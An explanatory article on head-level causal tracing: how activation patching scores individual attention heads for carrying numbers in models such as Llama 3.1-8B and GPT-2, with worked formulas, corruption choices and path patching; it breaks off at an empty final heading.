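# Head-level causal tracing: finding the attention heads that carry numerical values in a language model

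## Attention heads, number tokens and the origin of causal tracing

Head-level causal tracing is a method for finding which attention heads in a language model move a number from where it appears in the text to where the model uses it. Attention heads are small components that work in parallel. A researcher runs the model on a prompt such as "The sum of 25 and 7 is", then runs it again with one of the numbers blurred or swapped for another. A third run repeats the second but restores one head's output from the first run. If the original answer returns, wholly or in part, that head probably helped move the number. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks, and grew out of studies of gender bias and factual recall in language models.

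### Inside a transformer

A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, digits, punctuation marks) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Nearly all current models are transformers, which first turn each token into a vector called its embedding. In Llama 3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, that vector has 4,096 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds its results to them, so the vector at a given token position is always the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into one raw score, or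 logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities.

Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The MLP transforms the vector at each position using only that vector, and adds the result back at the same position. Attention combines information across positions, and the vector at a given position can take in material only from itself and earlier positions. Researchers look for number-carrying heads because only attention can move information about a number from one position to another. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that an attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, and that its output is the sum of theirs. A researcher can therefore replace one head's contribution and leave the other heads in the layer unchanged.

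In the prompt about 25 and 7, the model has to produce its answer at the last token, "is". The embedding of "is" contains no information about 25, and the MLPs at that position cannot read from other positions. At least one attention head therefore has to move the number, or something the model has computed from it, to "is". This can happen in more than one step. For example, a head in an early layer may copy information from "25" to "and", and a later head may copy it from there.

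### What one head reads and writes

Elhage and colleagues break the work of a head into three steps. The head multiplies the residual stream vector $x_j$ at each available position $j$ by a value matrix $W_V$, which gives a shorter "value vector". It then takes a weighted average of these value vectors, with attention weights $A_{ij}$ that are never negative and sum to one. Finally it multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$ and adds the product to the residual stream at its own position $i$:

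$$\text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

(The formula omits layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors before the head reads them.) A separate calculation produces the weights, using two further matrices to compare the vector at position $i$ with the vector at each position $j$. A head's output can therefore change because where it reads from changes or because what it copies changes.

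Suppose that a head at "is" puts 0.9 of its attention weight on the token "25", and we replace 25 with 40. The weights may well stay the same, because the head may attend to whatever number is in that position, and a plot of them would then look the same in both runs. The head's output still changes, because $W_V x_j$ now comes from a different token.

The head also copies only part of the vector. Its value vectors are short, often 64 or 128 entries, so the product of its value and output matrices has low rank. As *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) explains, each head can read from and write to only a small subspace of the residual stream. In Llama 3.1-8B, which has 32 heads per layer, that subspace has at most 128 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions. The head might carry the size of the number from "25" to "is", or its last digit, or merely the fact that a number is there, and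 the attention weights alone don't show which.

### How a number becomes tokens

The example has so far treated 25 as one token, which is true only in some models. Llama 3.1-8B has a separate token for every integer from 0 to 999, and *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B* (Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a key reason for choosing the model. The range is shorter in two older open models. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports 0 to 361 for GPT-J and 0 to 557 for Pythia-6.9B. Tokenizers split longer numbers into chunks. In an example from *Benford's Curse* (2025), a multi-digit tokenizer splits 2718281 from the left into 271, 828 and 1, so the chunks do not line up with thousands and millions.

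Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, gives each digit its own token, as do Llama 2, Mistral-7B and Gemma 2. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026), the newer Llama models and OpenAI's latest open-weight models instead have a token for every number of one, two or three digits. Neither scheme encodes a number's value in its tokens. A model with three-digit tokens learns separate embeddings for 153 and 154 from the contexts in which they appear, and any information that the two numbers are adjacent has to come from that training.

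The tokenization scheme determines which positions hold the number. In Llama 3.1, 47 is a single token, so there is one token to corrupt. Qwen2.5 splits it into 4 and 7, and because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, the vector at "4" cannot reflect whether the number is 4, 47 or 471. Either a head in an earlier layer moves the 4 to the position of the 7, where the model can assemble the value, or heads in later layers have to collect the digits one by one. Corrupting only the 7 changes the number by a few units, while corrupting only the 4 changes it by tens, so the two tests may well point to different heads.

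A model with one-digit tokens also outputs its answer one digit at a time, so a measurement on the next token captures only the first digit. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, a study of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by using only pairs of two-digit numbers with different leading digits, which make up about 90% of all two-digit pairs.

### When a head carries a value

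In this report, an attention head carries a number if its output at some position changes when the number changes, and if transplanting that output into a run with a different number changes the model's answer accordingly.

The second part implies the first, because transplanting an identical output would do nothing. The two are still worth separating, since researchers often establish only the first. They can do so by probing, which means training a simple regression to read the number off the model's internal vectors. Chowdhury and colleagues, who use both techniques, note that a probe tests whether information is present, whether or not the model uses it. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) make the same criticism in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, where they point out that probes yield only a correlation.

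The change in the model's answer must also match the transplanted value. If a head carries the first number in the sum, copying its output from the run on "The sum of 25 and 7 is" into the run on "The sum of 40 and 7 is" should move the model's preference from 47 towards 32. If 47 became less probable but 32 did not become more probable, that would show only that the transplant had disrupted the model.

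The matching answer depends on how the model does the task. Hindupur and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the maximum of two numbers. Head 14 in layer 14 attends to the first number whatever its value and copies information about it to the position of the second. The head's output varies with the size of the number along a single direction, so it appears to fit the definition above. When the researchers moved activations from a prompt with 60 and 10 into a prompt with 3 and 10, the model answered 3, not 60. The model works out which position holds the larger number and then takes the answer from that position in the prompt it has been given. The transplanted activations made it choose the first position, which held 3 in this prompt. A researcher who watched only for 60 would have wrongly concluded that the intervention had failed, even though the comparison had used the transplanted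 magnitude. The answer to look for is therefore the one that the rest of the model would compute from the transplanted value and its own unaltered prompt.

### From gender bias to facts

The idea of testing a language model's component by transplanting its activity comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical technique for studying cause and effect. Vig and colleagues explain the technique with a drug that gives patients headaches, which they treat with aspirin. The aspirin also affects their health, so an analyst wants to separate the drug's direct effect from its effect through the aspirin. In a language model, an individual neuron or attention head corresponds to the aspirin. Researchers can run a model on the same sentence under any intervention, whereas a doctor can never see the same patient both with and without the drug.

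Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2, an early family of OpenAI models. Given "The nurse said that", the model assigned a probability of about 22.4% to "she" and 3.1% to "he". With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 2.4% and 31.5%. To measure how much of this kind of shift passes through each component, they kept the original sentence and set that one component to the state it would have had under the changed sentence.

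For attention heads, they used longer sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people, and swapped "she" for "he". They already showed the results for GPT-2 small as a head-by-layer heatmap, with 12 layers of 12 heads. Most of the effect came from a few heads in the middle layers, and intervening on 10 heads matched the effect of intervening on all 144. A copy of the model with random weights showed no such pattern.

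However, they transplanted the attention weights $A_{ij}$, not the head's output. This works for pronouns, where the question is which person the head attends to, but it works badly for numbers. The Qwen head described above attends to the first number regardless of its value, so swapping its attention weights between two prompts would change almost nothing, even though the head carries that value.

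Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to find where a model stores facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They corrupted the input and looked for the clean states that would restore the correct output, reversing the earlier approach of inserting a foreign state into an uncorrupted run. They tested GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, on 1,000 factual prompts that it completed correctly.

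On these prompts the model gave the right answer a mean probability of 27.0%. Meng and colleagues then added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"), with three times the standard deviation of token embeddings, using ten draws of noise for each prompt. The mean fell to 8.47%, a drop of about 18.6 percentage points. They wanted to know how much of this drop restoring a single state could reverse.

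Large effects appeared in two regions. The late site is in the last layers at the last token, where a large effect is expected because the model reads its prediction from there. The early site, which was a new finding, is in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. Restoring a single residual stream vector there, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points on average. MLPs accounted for most of the effect at that position, peaking at 6.6 points against 1.6 for attention, while attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs recall the fact while the model processes the subject, and that attention in higher layers then copies it to the last token. Number tracing looks for the kind of transport described in that second step.

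They report in their appendix that restoring one attention layer or one MLP by itself generally had a negligible effect, so they restored ten consecutive attention layers or MLPs at a time. GPT-2 XL has 25 heads in each layer, so one cell of their attention heatmap can combine the effects of 250 heads without showing which of them did the copying. If restoring a whole attention layer has little effect, restoring a single head might have even less. That depends on how concentrated the effect is in particular heads, and for numbers it is sometimes very concentrated, as the Qwen head suggests.

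Later work has narrowed what such traces can establish. Meng and colleagues used theirs to choose which layer to edit when rewriting a fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested that step on 652 facts in GPT-J and found it unsupported. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in how well an edit worked, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. A trace locates information as it passes through the model in one run, which is different from locating the weights to change. The sites also vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment across 17 models. The early MLP site held for GPT and Llama models, but the earliest attention layers mattered more in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, so layer numbers found in one family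 are a poor guide to another.

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) next studied arithmetic in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*. To their knowledge, it was the first attempt to apply mechanistic interpretability to mathematical reasoning. They ran pairs of questions that differed only in their operands and transplanted activations from one to the other. They worked mainly with GPT-J and used only numbers from 1 to 300, which its tokenizer represents as single tokens. Their evidence suggested that attention carries the operands to the last token, but they treated the output of each attention layer as one block and, in discussing limitations, left the search for the specific heads to others.

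That search had begun elsewhere at about the same time. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) examined individual heads that pass the last two digits of a year to the MLPs that do the comparing. *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation* (2024) turned to arithmetic and identified heads that attend strongly to the operands, including head 11 of layer 13 and head 22 of layer 12.

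## How the score of one attention head is computed

An attention head's score measures how much of the damage from corrupting one number disappears when researchers restore only that head's original output. Computing it takes the three runs outlined earlier, and researchers repeat the third run for every head.

The procedure is called "activation patching", "causal tracing" or "interchange intervention", which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, treat as names for one technique. Patching a vector inside the model means overwriting it with one stored from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise against the name "causal tracing" because some researchers use it only for corruption with random noise and others use it for any transfer from a clean run into a corrupted one.

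### The procedure

The researcher starts with a prompt that the model completes correctly and chooses one number token in it to corrupt. The steps are then:

1. **Clean run.** Run the model on the original prompt. Store the output of every head at every token position, and record how strongly the model favours the correct answer.
2. **Corrupted run.** Run the model on the same prompt with the number token corrupted, by noise or by replacement, and record the same measurement.
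3. **Restored run.** Run the corrupted prompt again. When the computation reaches the chosen head, overwrite its output with the stored clean one. Let the model finish, and record the measurement a third time.
4. **Score.** Work out how far the measurement has moved from its corrupted value back towards its clean value.
5. **Sweep.** Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every head under study. Start from the plain corrupted prompt each time, so that no more than one head is ever clean.
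6. **Average.** Repeat everything on many prompts and average each head's scores.

In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) ran such a sweep on all 1,152 heads (36 layers of 32) of Qwen3-VL-8B, an Alibaba model that takes images as well as text. They asked the model which letter was inside a given shape in a picture. They replaced each head's output separately at a single token, changed nothing else in the run, and measured the effect on 200 pairs of prompts. They then took the 16 heads with the largest effects, all in layers 15 to 21, and replaced their outputs together on 500 new pairs. The model switched to the predicted answer in 85.9% of cases, compared with at most 0.1% when they used 16 random heads from the same layers.

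### From three runs to one number

Meng and colleagues used the probability of the correct answer as their measurement. Let $P_{\text{clean}}$ and $P_{\text{corr}}$ be that probability in the clean and corrupted runs, and $P_{\text{rest}}(\ell,h)$ the probability when head $h$ of layer $\ell$ has its clean output back. The damage done by the corruption, or total effect, is

$$\text{TE} = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corr}}$$

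and the part that the head restores, or indirect effect, is

$$\text{IE}(\ell,h) = P_{\text{rest}}(\ell,h) - P_{\text{corr}}$$

The term "indirect effect" comes from mediation analysis and corresponds to the drug's effect through the aspirin. Vig and colleagues also measure the direct effect, by changing the input while holding the intermediary fixed. Meng and colleagues found the direct effect noisy and uninformative, and tracing studies mostly report the indirect effect.

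An indirect effect of 5 percentage points is large if the corruption cost the model 6 points and small if it cost 80. Dividing by the total effect removes this ambiguity:

$$S_P(\ell,h) = \frac{P_{\text{rest}}(\ell,h) - P_{\text{corr}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corr}}}$$

For example, Meng and colleagues found that restoring the most influential residual stream vector in GPT-2 XL recovered, on average, 8.7 of the 18.6 points lost, a ratio of 0.47.

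Zhang and Nanda apply the same division to the logit difference, the model's raw score for the clean answer minus its raw score for the corrupted answer. With $D$ for the logit difference, the head score is

$$S(\ell,h) = \frac{D_{\text{rest}}(\ell,h) - D_{\text{corr}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corr}}}$$

A score of 0 means that restoring the head undid none of the corruption's effect, and a score of 1 means that it undid all of it. Most scores fall between these values, but the formula allows scores outside this range.

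Take an invented example. The clean prompt is "The box holds 40 apples. The number of apples in the box is", and the model answers 40. The corrupted prompt has 70 in place of 40, and the model answers 70. The logit difference is the logit of "40" minus the logit of "70". It is +5 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run, a gap of 9. When the researcher restores head A at the last token, it rises to +0.5. When the researcher restores head B instead, it falls to −4.9. The two scores are

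$$S(A) = \frac{0.5-(-4)}{5-(-4)} = \frac{4.5}{9} = 0.50 \qquad S(B) = \frac{-4.9-(-4)}{9} = -0.10$$

Head A's clean output undoes half of the damage. Head B's clean output makes the damage slightly worse, because it favours 70 over 40 more than the head's corrupted output did.

The probabilities give head A a different score. Suppose that the probability of "40" is 0.85 in the clean run, 0.015 in the corrupted run and 0.30 with head A restored. Then

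$$S_P(A) = \frac{0.30 - 0.015}{0.85 - 0.015} = \frac{0.285}{0.835} = 0.34$$

The scores of 0.50 and 0.34 differ because restoring head A also moved probability to tokens other than "40" and "70", which only the probability score reflects. The logit difference between "40" and "70" moved halfway back to its clean value, to +0.5. That makes "40" about 1.6 times as probable as "70", so "70" has a probability of about 0.18 and the remaining 0.52 falls on other tokens. In the clean and corrupted runs, those tokens received only about 0.15.

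Some studies leave out the division and report the plain change in logit difference. Wessel (2026) does this in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, which traces how three models learn an abstract pattern from examples in the prompt. The strongest head in one group in Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model, scores 1.40 with one example in the prompt and 9.02 with ten. These scores are in logits, not shares of the damage, so they are not comparable to a normalised score of 0.50. For a single prompt, the division does not affect which head scores highest, since every head has the same denominator. It matters when comparing prompts or models, or averaging over prompts.

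### Averaging over prompts

A score from one prompt may reflect some peculiarity of its wording, so researchers average. Over $N$ prompts, the average indirect effect of a head is

$$\text{AIE}(\ell,h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[P_{\text{rest},n}(\ell,h) - P_{\text{corr},n}\right]$$

Sample sizes are usually in the hundreds. Zhang and Nanda averaged over 500 prompts in their study of heads in GPT-2 small, and Wessel used 200 pairs per condition.

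When scores are normalised, it is safer to average the numerators and denominators over the prompts before dividing. Suppose a second invented prompt has a clean logit difference of +0.4, a corrupted one of −0.1 and a value of +0.6 with head A restored. Head A scores 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 on this prompt, and its mean score over the two prompts is 0.95. Dividing the summed numerators by the summed denominators instead gives 5.2/9.5, or 0.55. The model hardly distinguishes 40 from 70 on the second prompt, yet that prompt nearly doubles the mean score.

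Discarding prompts on which the model has low confidence also helps. Wessel describes a filter that keeps a pair only if the model gives the right answer a probability of at least 0.9 on both prompts. This guarantees a gap of at least 4.4 between the clean and corrupted logit differences. But when the prompt contained few examples, Gemma 2-2B and Qwen 3-4B rarely reached 0.9, even when they answered correctly. Wessel therefore kept every pair that the model got right, which retains more data but leaves some small denominators.

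When tracing numbers, the clean output restored to a head has to come from the matching prompt, not from an average over prompts. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for heads in GPT-J that carry a task, such as giving a word's opposite, which the model has to infer from examples. They corrupted the prompts by shuffling the example answers, then replaced a head's output with its mean output over 100 uncorrupted prompts for that task. Averaging preserves what the prompts have in common, which here was the task. In number tracing the value differs from prompt to prompt, so a mean output over prompts about boxes of 12, 40 and 95 apples would lose the individual values.

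### The part of the head to restore

"The head's output" could mean several vectors in the computation. Number tracing usually overwrites the head's weighted average of value vectors, before the output matrix acts on it. At position $i$ this average is

$$z_i^{(h)} = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^{(h)}\, W_V^{(h)}\, x_j$$

In Llama 3.1-8B, each head's $z$ has 128 entries. The model lays the 32 vectors of a layer end to end, which makes a vector of 4,096 entries, and multiplies the whole by one large output matrix. Todd and colleagues show in an appendix, building on Elhage and colleagues, that this is the same as giving each head its own block of the matrix and adding up the results:

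$$\text{attention output}_i = \sum_{h} W_O^{(h)} z_i^{(h)}$$

To restore head 14 (counting from 0), a researcher overwrites entries 1,792 to 1,919 of the long vector with the stored clean values. The other 31 heads keep their outputs from the corrupted run, so the layer's output changes by $W_O^{(14)}(z_{\text{clean}} - z_{\text{corr}})$. The researcher makes this swap before the output matrix is applied because afterward most software holds only the sum over all 32 heads, and a single head's contribution can't be recovered from that sum. Multiplying each head's block separately and swapping the product gives the same result but takes more work.

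Most recent models use grouped-query attention, which is a further reason to intervene at this point. A head computes its attention weights by comparing a query vector, made at the position where the head writes, with key vectors made at the positions it can read. In older models such as GPT-2, every head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory when the model generates text. Each layer of Llama 3.1-8B has 32 heads but only 8 sets of keys and values, so four heads share each set.

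If a researcher restored the value vector at the position of "40" in such a model, all four heads that read it would change at once, and the score would apply to the whole group. Restoring a key would likewise change where all four heads attend. But each head has its own queries, and therefore its own attention weights and its own $z$, which the output matrix has not yet mixed with those of the other heads. Wessel gives this as the reason for intervening on $z$, and Gandikota and colleagues do the same in Qwen3-VL-8B, where four heads also share each set of keys.

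Restoring $z$ brings back both where the head attended and what it copied, so either could explain a high score. If the corruption drew the head's attention away from the number, restoring $z$ also undoes that. Gandikota and colleagues separated the two effects by replacing queries, keys and values one kind at a time. When they moved only the queries of eight heads from one run into a second, the model looked for the first run's shape in the second run's picture, and answered accordingly in 81.0% of cases. Replacing only the values tests whether a head carries a number. If the answer still changes, the head copies the number's value, and its attention pattern alone does not account for the score. In a model with grouped-query attention, several heads share the same values, so this test needs software that gives each head its own copy, as the interpretability library TransformerLens does.

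### What the later layers do

After the head is restored, "future computations execute without further intervention," as Meng and colleagues put it. Suppose that head A is in layer 14 and the researcher restores it at the last token. The residual stream at that token now contains one clean contribution among otherwise corrupted ones. Every later head and MLP recomputes its output from this mixture.

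Some later components may amplify the clean signal that head A restores, while others counteract it. The vector at the number's position still represents 70, so any later head that reads that position will copy 70 to the last token, as it did in the corrupted run. A head can therefore be important to the model's ordinary behaviour and still score well below 1, because the corrupted number arrives by every other route and weakens the effect of the head's clean signal.

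Head A's score can also reflect what earlier layers did. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, a clean output from one layer already reflects clean versions of everything before it. Head A's stored output comes from a run in which layers 1 to 13 all processed 40, so an earlier head may have carried the 40 from the number token to the word "apples", and head A may have only copied it from there. In that case, head A's high score would be evidence that the number passes through head A, but not that head A fetched it from the number token.

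Chowdhury and colleagues kept one position from recomputing freely when they studied how Llama 3.1-8B continues number sequences whose pattern lies in the differences between neighbouring numbers. Their corrupted sequence was 100 repeated 29 times. At one position at a time, they replaced the whole residual stream vector with its clean value in a chosen layer and every layer after it, and they also replaced the last token's queries in the layers above. They then measured how much this raised the probability of 100 plus the difference the model should have retrieved. They held the position clean in all later layers to stop those layers from washing out a weak signal. The drawback is that the experiment shows which position supplies the information and from which layer onwards, but not which head reads it.

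### Choosing the restored position

A head writes an output at every token position, so step 3 of the procedure requires choosing where to restore it. Many studies restore it at the last token, because the model computes its prediction there. For example, the 2026 study *From Correlation to Cause* restores each head's $z$ at the last token of the prompt in GPT-2 small. This method finds heads that move information to the last token, but it cannot find heads that act only at earlier positions, such as one that copies 40 to "apples".

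Zhang and Nanda restored each head's output at all positions at once. This detects a head's effect wherever it writes, but the score doesn't identify the position. The score may also be higher than at any single position, because the head's output can affect the answer through several positions.

A middle option is to sweep two or more chosen positions and score the heads separately at each. *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) did this for logic puzzles. Restoring heads at the corrupted tokens revealed heads in earlier layers that read the facts and rules, and restoring them at the token just before the answer revealed later heads that make the selection. Gandikota and colleagues found a similar division. The 16 heads from their sweep do the matching at the word for the shape, and a second group, mostly in layers 19 to 23, carries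 the result to the colon that precedes the answer, so a sweep of only the colon would have missed the first group.

Restoring a head has no effect at some positions. In the apples example, the words "The box holds" come before the number. Attention never reads ahead, so the vectors at these words are identical in the clean and corrupted runs, in every layer and every head, and restoring a head there gives a score of 0. If a sweep gives any other score there, apart from rounding error, the code probably has a fault. In the last layer, restoring a head can affect the score only at the last token, because no later layer can move information there from other positions.

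Restoring by position also requires matching tokens to have the same position in both prompts. If the clean prompt has 40 and the corrupted one has 1000, a model that splits 1000 into more tokens than 40 shifts every later word, and the stored output for "is" would be restored at a different token. Researchers who replace numbers therefore choose replacements with the same number of tokens.

### Total and direct effects

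Because later layers recompute freely, a head's score measures its total effect on the answer, by any route. (Meng and colleagues use "total effect" for a different quantity, the damage done by the corruption.) Part of the head's effect may be direct, when it writes something into the residual stream that raises the logit of "40" without involving any other head. The rest is indirect and passes through later heads that read what this one wrote.

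A head's direct and total effects can differ widely. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) examined how Chinchilla, a large DeepMind model, answers multiple-choice questions. The study used activation patching to measure the total effects of the 45 components with the largest direct effects, and found that total effect followed direct effect "only somewhat". The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, while head 18 in layer 24 had a very large total effect, most of which came through later heads that pick out the correct letter. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) notes that after an ordinary head replacement, a change in the logits does not show whether the head caused it directly or through another component.

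Path patching separates these routes. Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced it in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It works in the opposite direction from a head score, since it puts one corrupted head into an otherwise clean run, and it takes four passes through the model:

1. Run the corrupted prompt and store every head's output.
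2. Run the clean prompt and do the same.
3. Run the clean prompt again with the head under test (the sender) set to its corrupted output. Force every other head to repeat its clean output, and let the MLPs recompute. Save what reaches the receiver, which is the component at the far end of the route.
4. Run the clean prompt once more with only the receiver set to the saved value, and measure how the logit difference changes.

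The forced outputs in step 3 block every route through a third head. The researcher uses the end of the residual stream as the receiver to measure a head's direct effect on the answer, or one of head C's inputs, such as its queries, to test whether head A feeds head C. Wang and colleagues found that heads 6 and 9 in layer 9 and head 0 in layer 10 directly support the correct name, and that head 7 in layer 10 works against it. *From Correlation to Cause* found the same pattern in total effects, with a strongly negative score for head 7 in layer 10. The agreement is unsurprising because the model has only 12 layers, so these heads have few later heads to act through.

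The same idea applies to a restored run. In the apples example, suppose the researcher restores head A but keeps every later head at its corrupted output, and the logit difference rises from −4 to only −2.5. Head A's direct share would be 1.5/9, or 0.17, and about two thirds of its score of 0.50 would depend on later heads. Subtracting the direct share from the score gives only an approximate figure for the later heads, because the effects of different routes do not add up exactly.

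Wang and colleagues count a head's effect as direct if it reaches the output without passing through other heads, even if it passes through MLPs. In arithmetic, for example, a head might bring 25 to the last token, where an MLP adds 7. Their definition would give this head a large direct effect, but a stricter one that counts only what the head itself adds to the score of "32" might give it almost none. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, a study of how GPT-2 handles years, used path patching to measure what components contribute straight to the logits. The results matched those of the logit lens, which takes less compute and converts a component's output directly into token scores, but ignores the final layer normalisation. A head restored at an earlier token, such as "apples", has no direct effect under either definition, because another head must still carry its output to the last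 token.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe two cases that ordinary head replacement cannot distinguish. Head A may influence the answer only through head C, or it may influence the answer directly while head C also reads A's output and strengthens or weakens the signal. Path patching can distinguish them because it finds a direct route from A to the answer only in the second case. But Nguyen and colleagues' formula for pairs of heads corrupts the sender and records how the receiver changes without fixing the heads in between, so a high value can include influence that passed through a third head.

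Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) extended the method from single routes to any set of routes in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*. The researcher chooses the routes thought to matter, feeds all the others from a different input, and measures how much of the model's behaviour remains. The team tested this on induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. In a two-layer model, the standard account of how these heads get their information explained 28.2% of their effect. Adding routes through first-layer heads that attend to their own position, and narrowing one of the original routes, raised the figure to 48.6%.

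## How to corrupt a number and which measure to use

A head's score compares a restored run with a corrupted run, so it can reflect only information that the corruption removed. Researchers corrupt a number either by adding noise to its embedding or by replacing it with another number. They also choose how to measure the change in the model's answer. Either choice can change which heads score highest, even with the same model and prompts.

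### What noise and replacement remove

Meng and colleagues' recipe for noise, which is still the usual one, changes the token's embedding $e$ to

$$\tilde{e} = e + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}\left(0, (3\sigma)^2 I\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the token embeddings. If their entries average about zero, the noise is roughly three times as long as a typical embedding, and the noisy embedding resembles no real token. The model loses the value 40, along with the fact that a number stood there and how many digits it had. A single draw of noise might push the answer one way by chance, so the method averages over several draws, each of which needs its own runs.

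Replacing 40 with 70 leaves an ordinary sentence in which the box still holds a two-digit number of apples, and only the value has changed. A head that behaves the same way for any number has nearly the same output in both runs, so restoring it does almost nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them finds components that handle the difference between the two people, but not components that signal that the answer is a country. In a number prompt, the equivalent is a head that signals that a number comes next. Noise can disable such a head, and restoring it then raises the probability of every number, including "40". The head may therefore score well under noise without carrying the value.

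Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the method is also highly sensitive to the amount of noise, and that the model can still recover the correct answer at a level slightly below Meng and colleagues' setting. More noise makes recovery less likely but disrupts the rest of the model's processing more.

### Noise and replacement compared in GPT-2 small

In 2023 Zhang and Nanda tested how much the choice matters. They used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". In their main experiment on heads, they corrupted only the second "John". To test replacement, they changed it to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. To test noise, they used Meng and colleagues' recipe. They restored one head at a time over 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its average effect was two standard deviations from the mean over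 all heads.

When Zhang and Nanda measured logit difference, noise and replacement gave similar lists of heads. Both detected heads 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 and 9.9 as helpful (5.5 is head 5 of layer 5, counting from 0) and heads 10.7 and 11.10 as harmful. Noise also detected head 3.0. The lists differed more when the measure was probability, because noise missed 8.10 and 9.9 and replacement missed 3.0 and 11.10.

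Noise also gave head 0.10 a negative score on Zhang and Nanda's measures, and the score passed the detection threshold for probability and KL divergence. The sign is wrong, because Wang and colleagues had shown that this head helps the model by detecting at the second "John" that the name has already appeared. Head 0.10 is in layer 0, so it reads the noisy embedding directly, and attention plots showed that its usual pattern had largely disappeared.

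The disruption also reached later layers. The model's "name mover" heads, which work at the last token and copy the name they attend to, put an average of 0.58 of their attention on "Mary" on clean prompts. After replacement they behaved the same way with the two names switched, but under noise they split their attention, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John". Zhang and Nanda then restored the value vectors of the heads that steer the name movers. This recovered the whole logit difference under replacement (a score of 1.04) but only about half of it under noise (0.49), so using noise would make the same heads look about half as important.

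Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative, but they recommend replacement whenever a similar token of the same length is available, which is nearly always the case for numbers.

The choice of token to corrupt mattered at least as much. When Zhang and Nanda left the second "John" unchanged and corrupted the other two names, most combinations of corruption and measure detected all three name movers, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, whereas every combination in the earlier experiment had missed 9.6 and 10.0. But the new experiment detected none of the heads that steer the name movers. For a prompt with two numbers, a sweep that corrupts one of them can likewise miss heads that matter for the other.

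### Greater-than and arithmetic prompts

Noise did worse on a task with numbers. Zhang and Nanda gave GPT-2 small 300 prompts of the form "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 45. They either replaced 45 with 01 or added noise to it, and again restored single heads. These are the heads they detected as helpful:

| Corruption | Measure | Heads |
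|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Logit difference | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1, 10.4 |
| Replacement | Probability | 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 |
| Replacement | KL divergence | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 0.9, 7.10, 8.10, 9.1, 10.4 |
| Noise | KL divergence or probability (same list) | 5.5, 6.1, 6.9, 7.10, 7.11, 8.8, 9.1 |

Earlier studies with more elaborate methods had identified heads 6.9, 7.10, 8.11 and 9.1. Corrupting by replacement and measuring logit difference recovered all four, while corrupting with noise and using the same measure recovered only 7.10 and 9.1. The noise results were also unstable across measures, as head 6.1 counted as helpful by probability but harmful by logit difference.

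In their arithmetic experiments, Zhang and Nanda restored MLP layers rather than heads. They gave GPT-J addition, subtraction and multiplication problems and corrupted both operands. For addition and subtraction, replacement concentrated the effect in a few layers up to four times more sharply than noise did. For multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same concentration. On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, however, the peak was two to five times higher under noise than under replacement. A researcher therefore can't correct noise-based scores with a constant factor.

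### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

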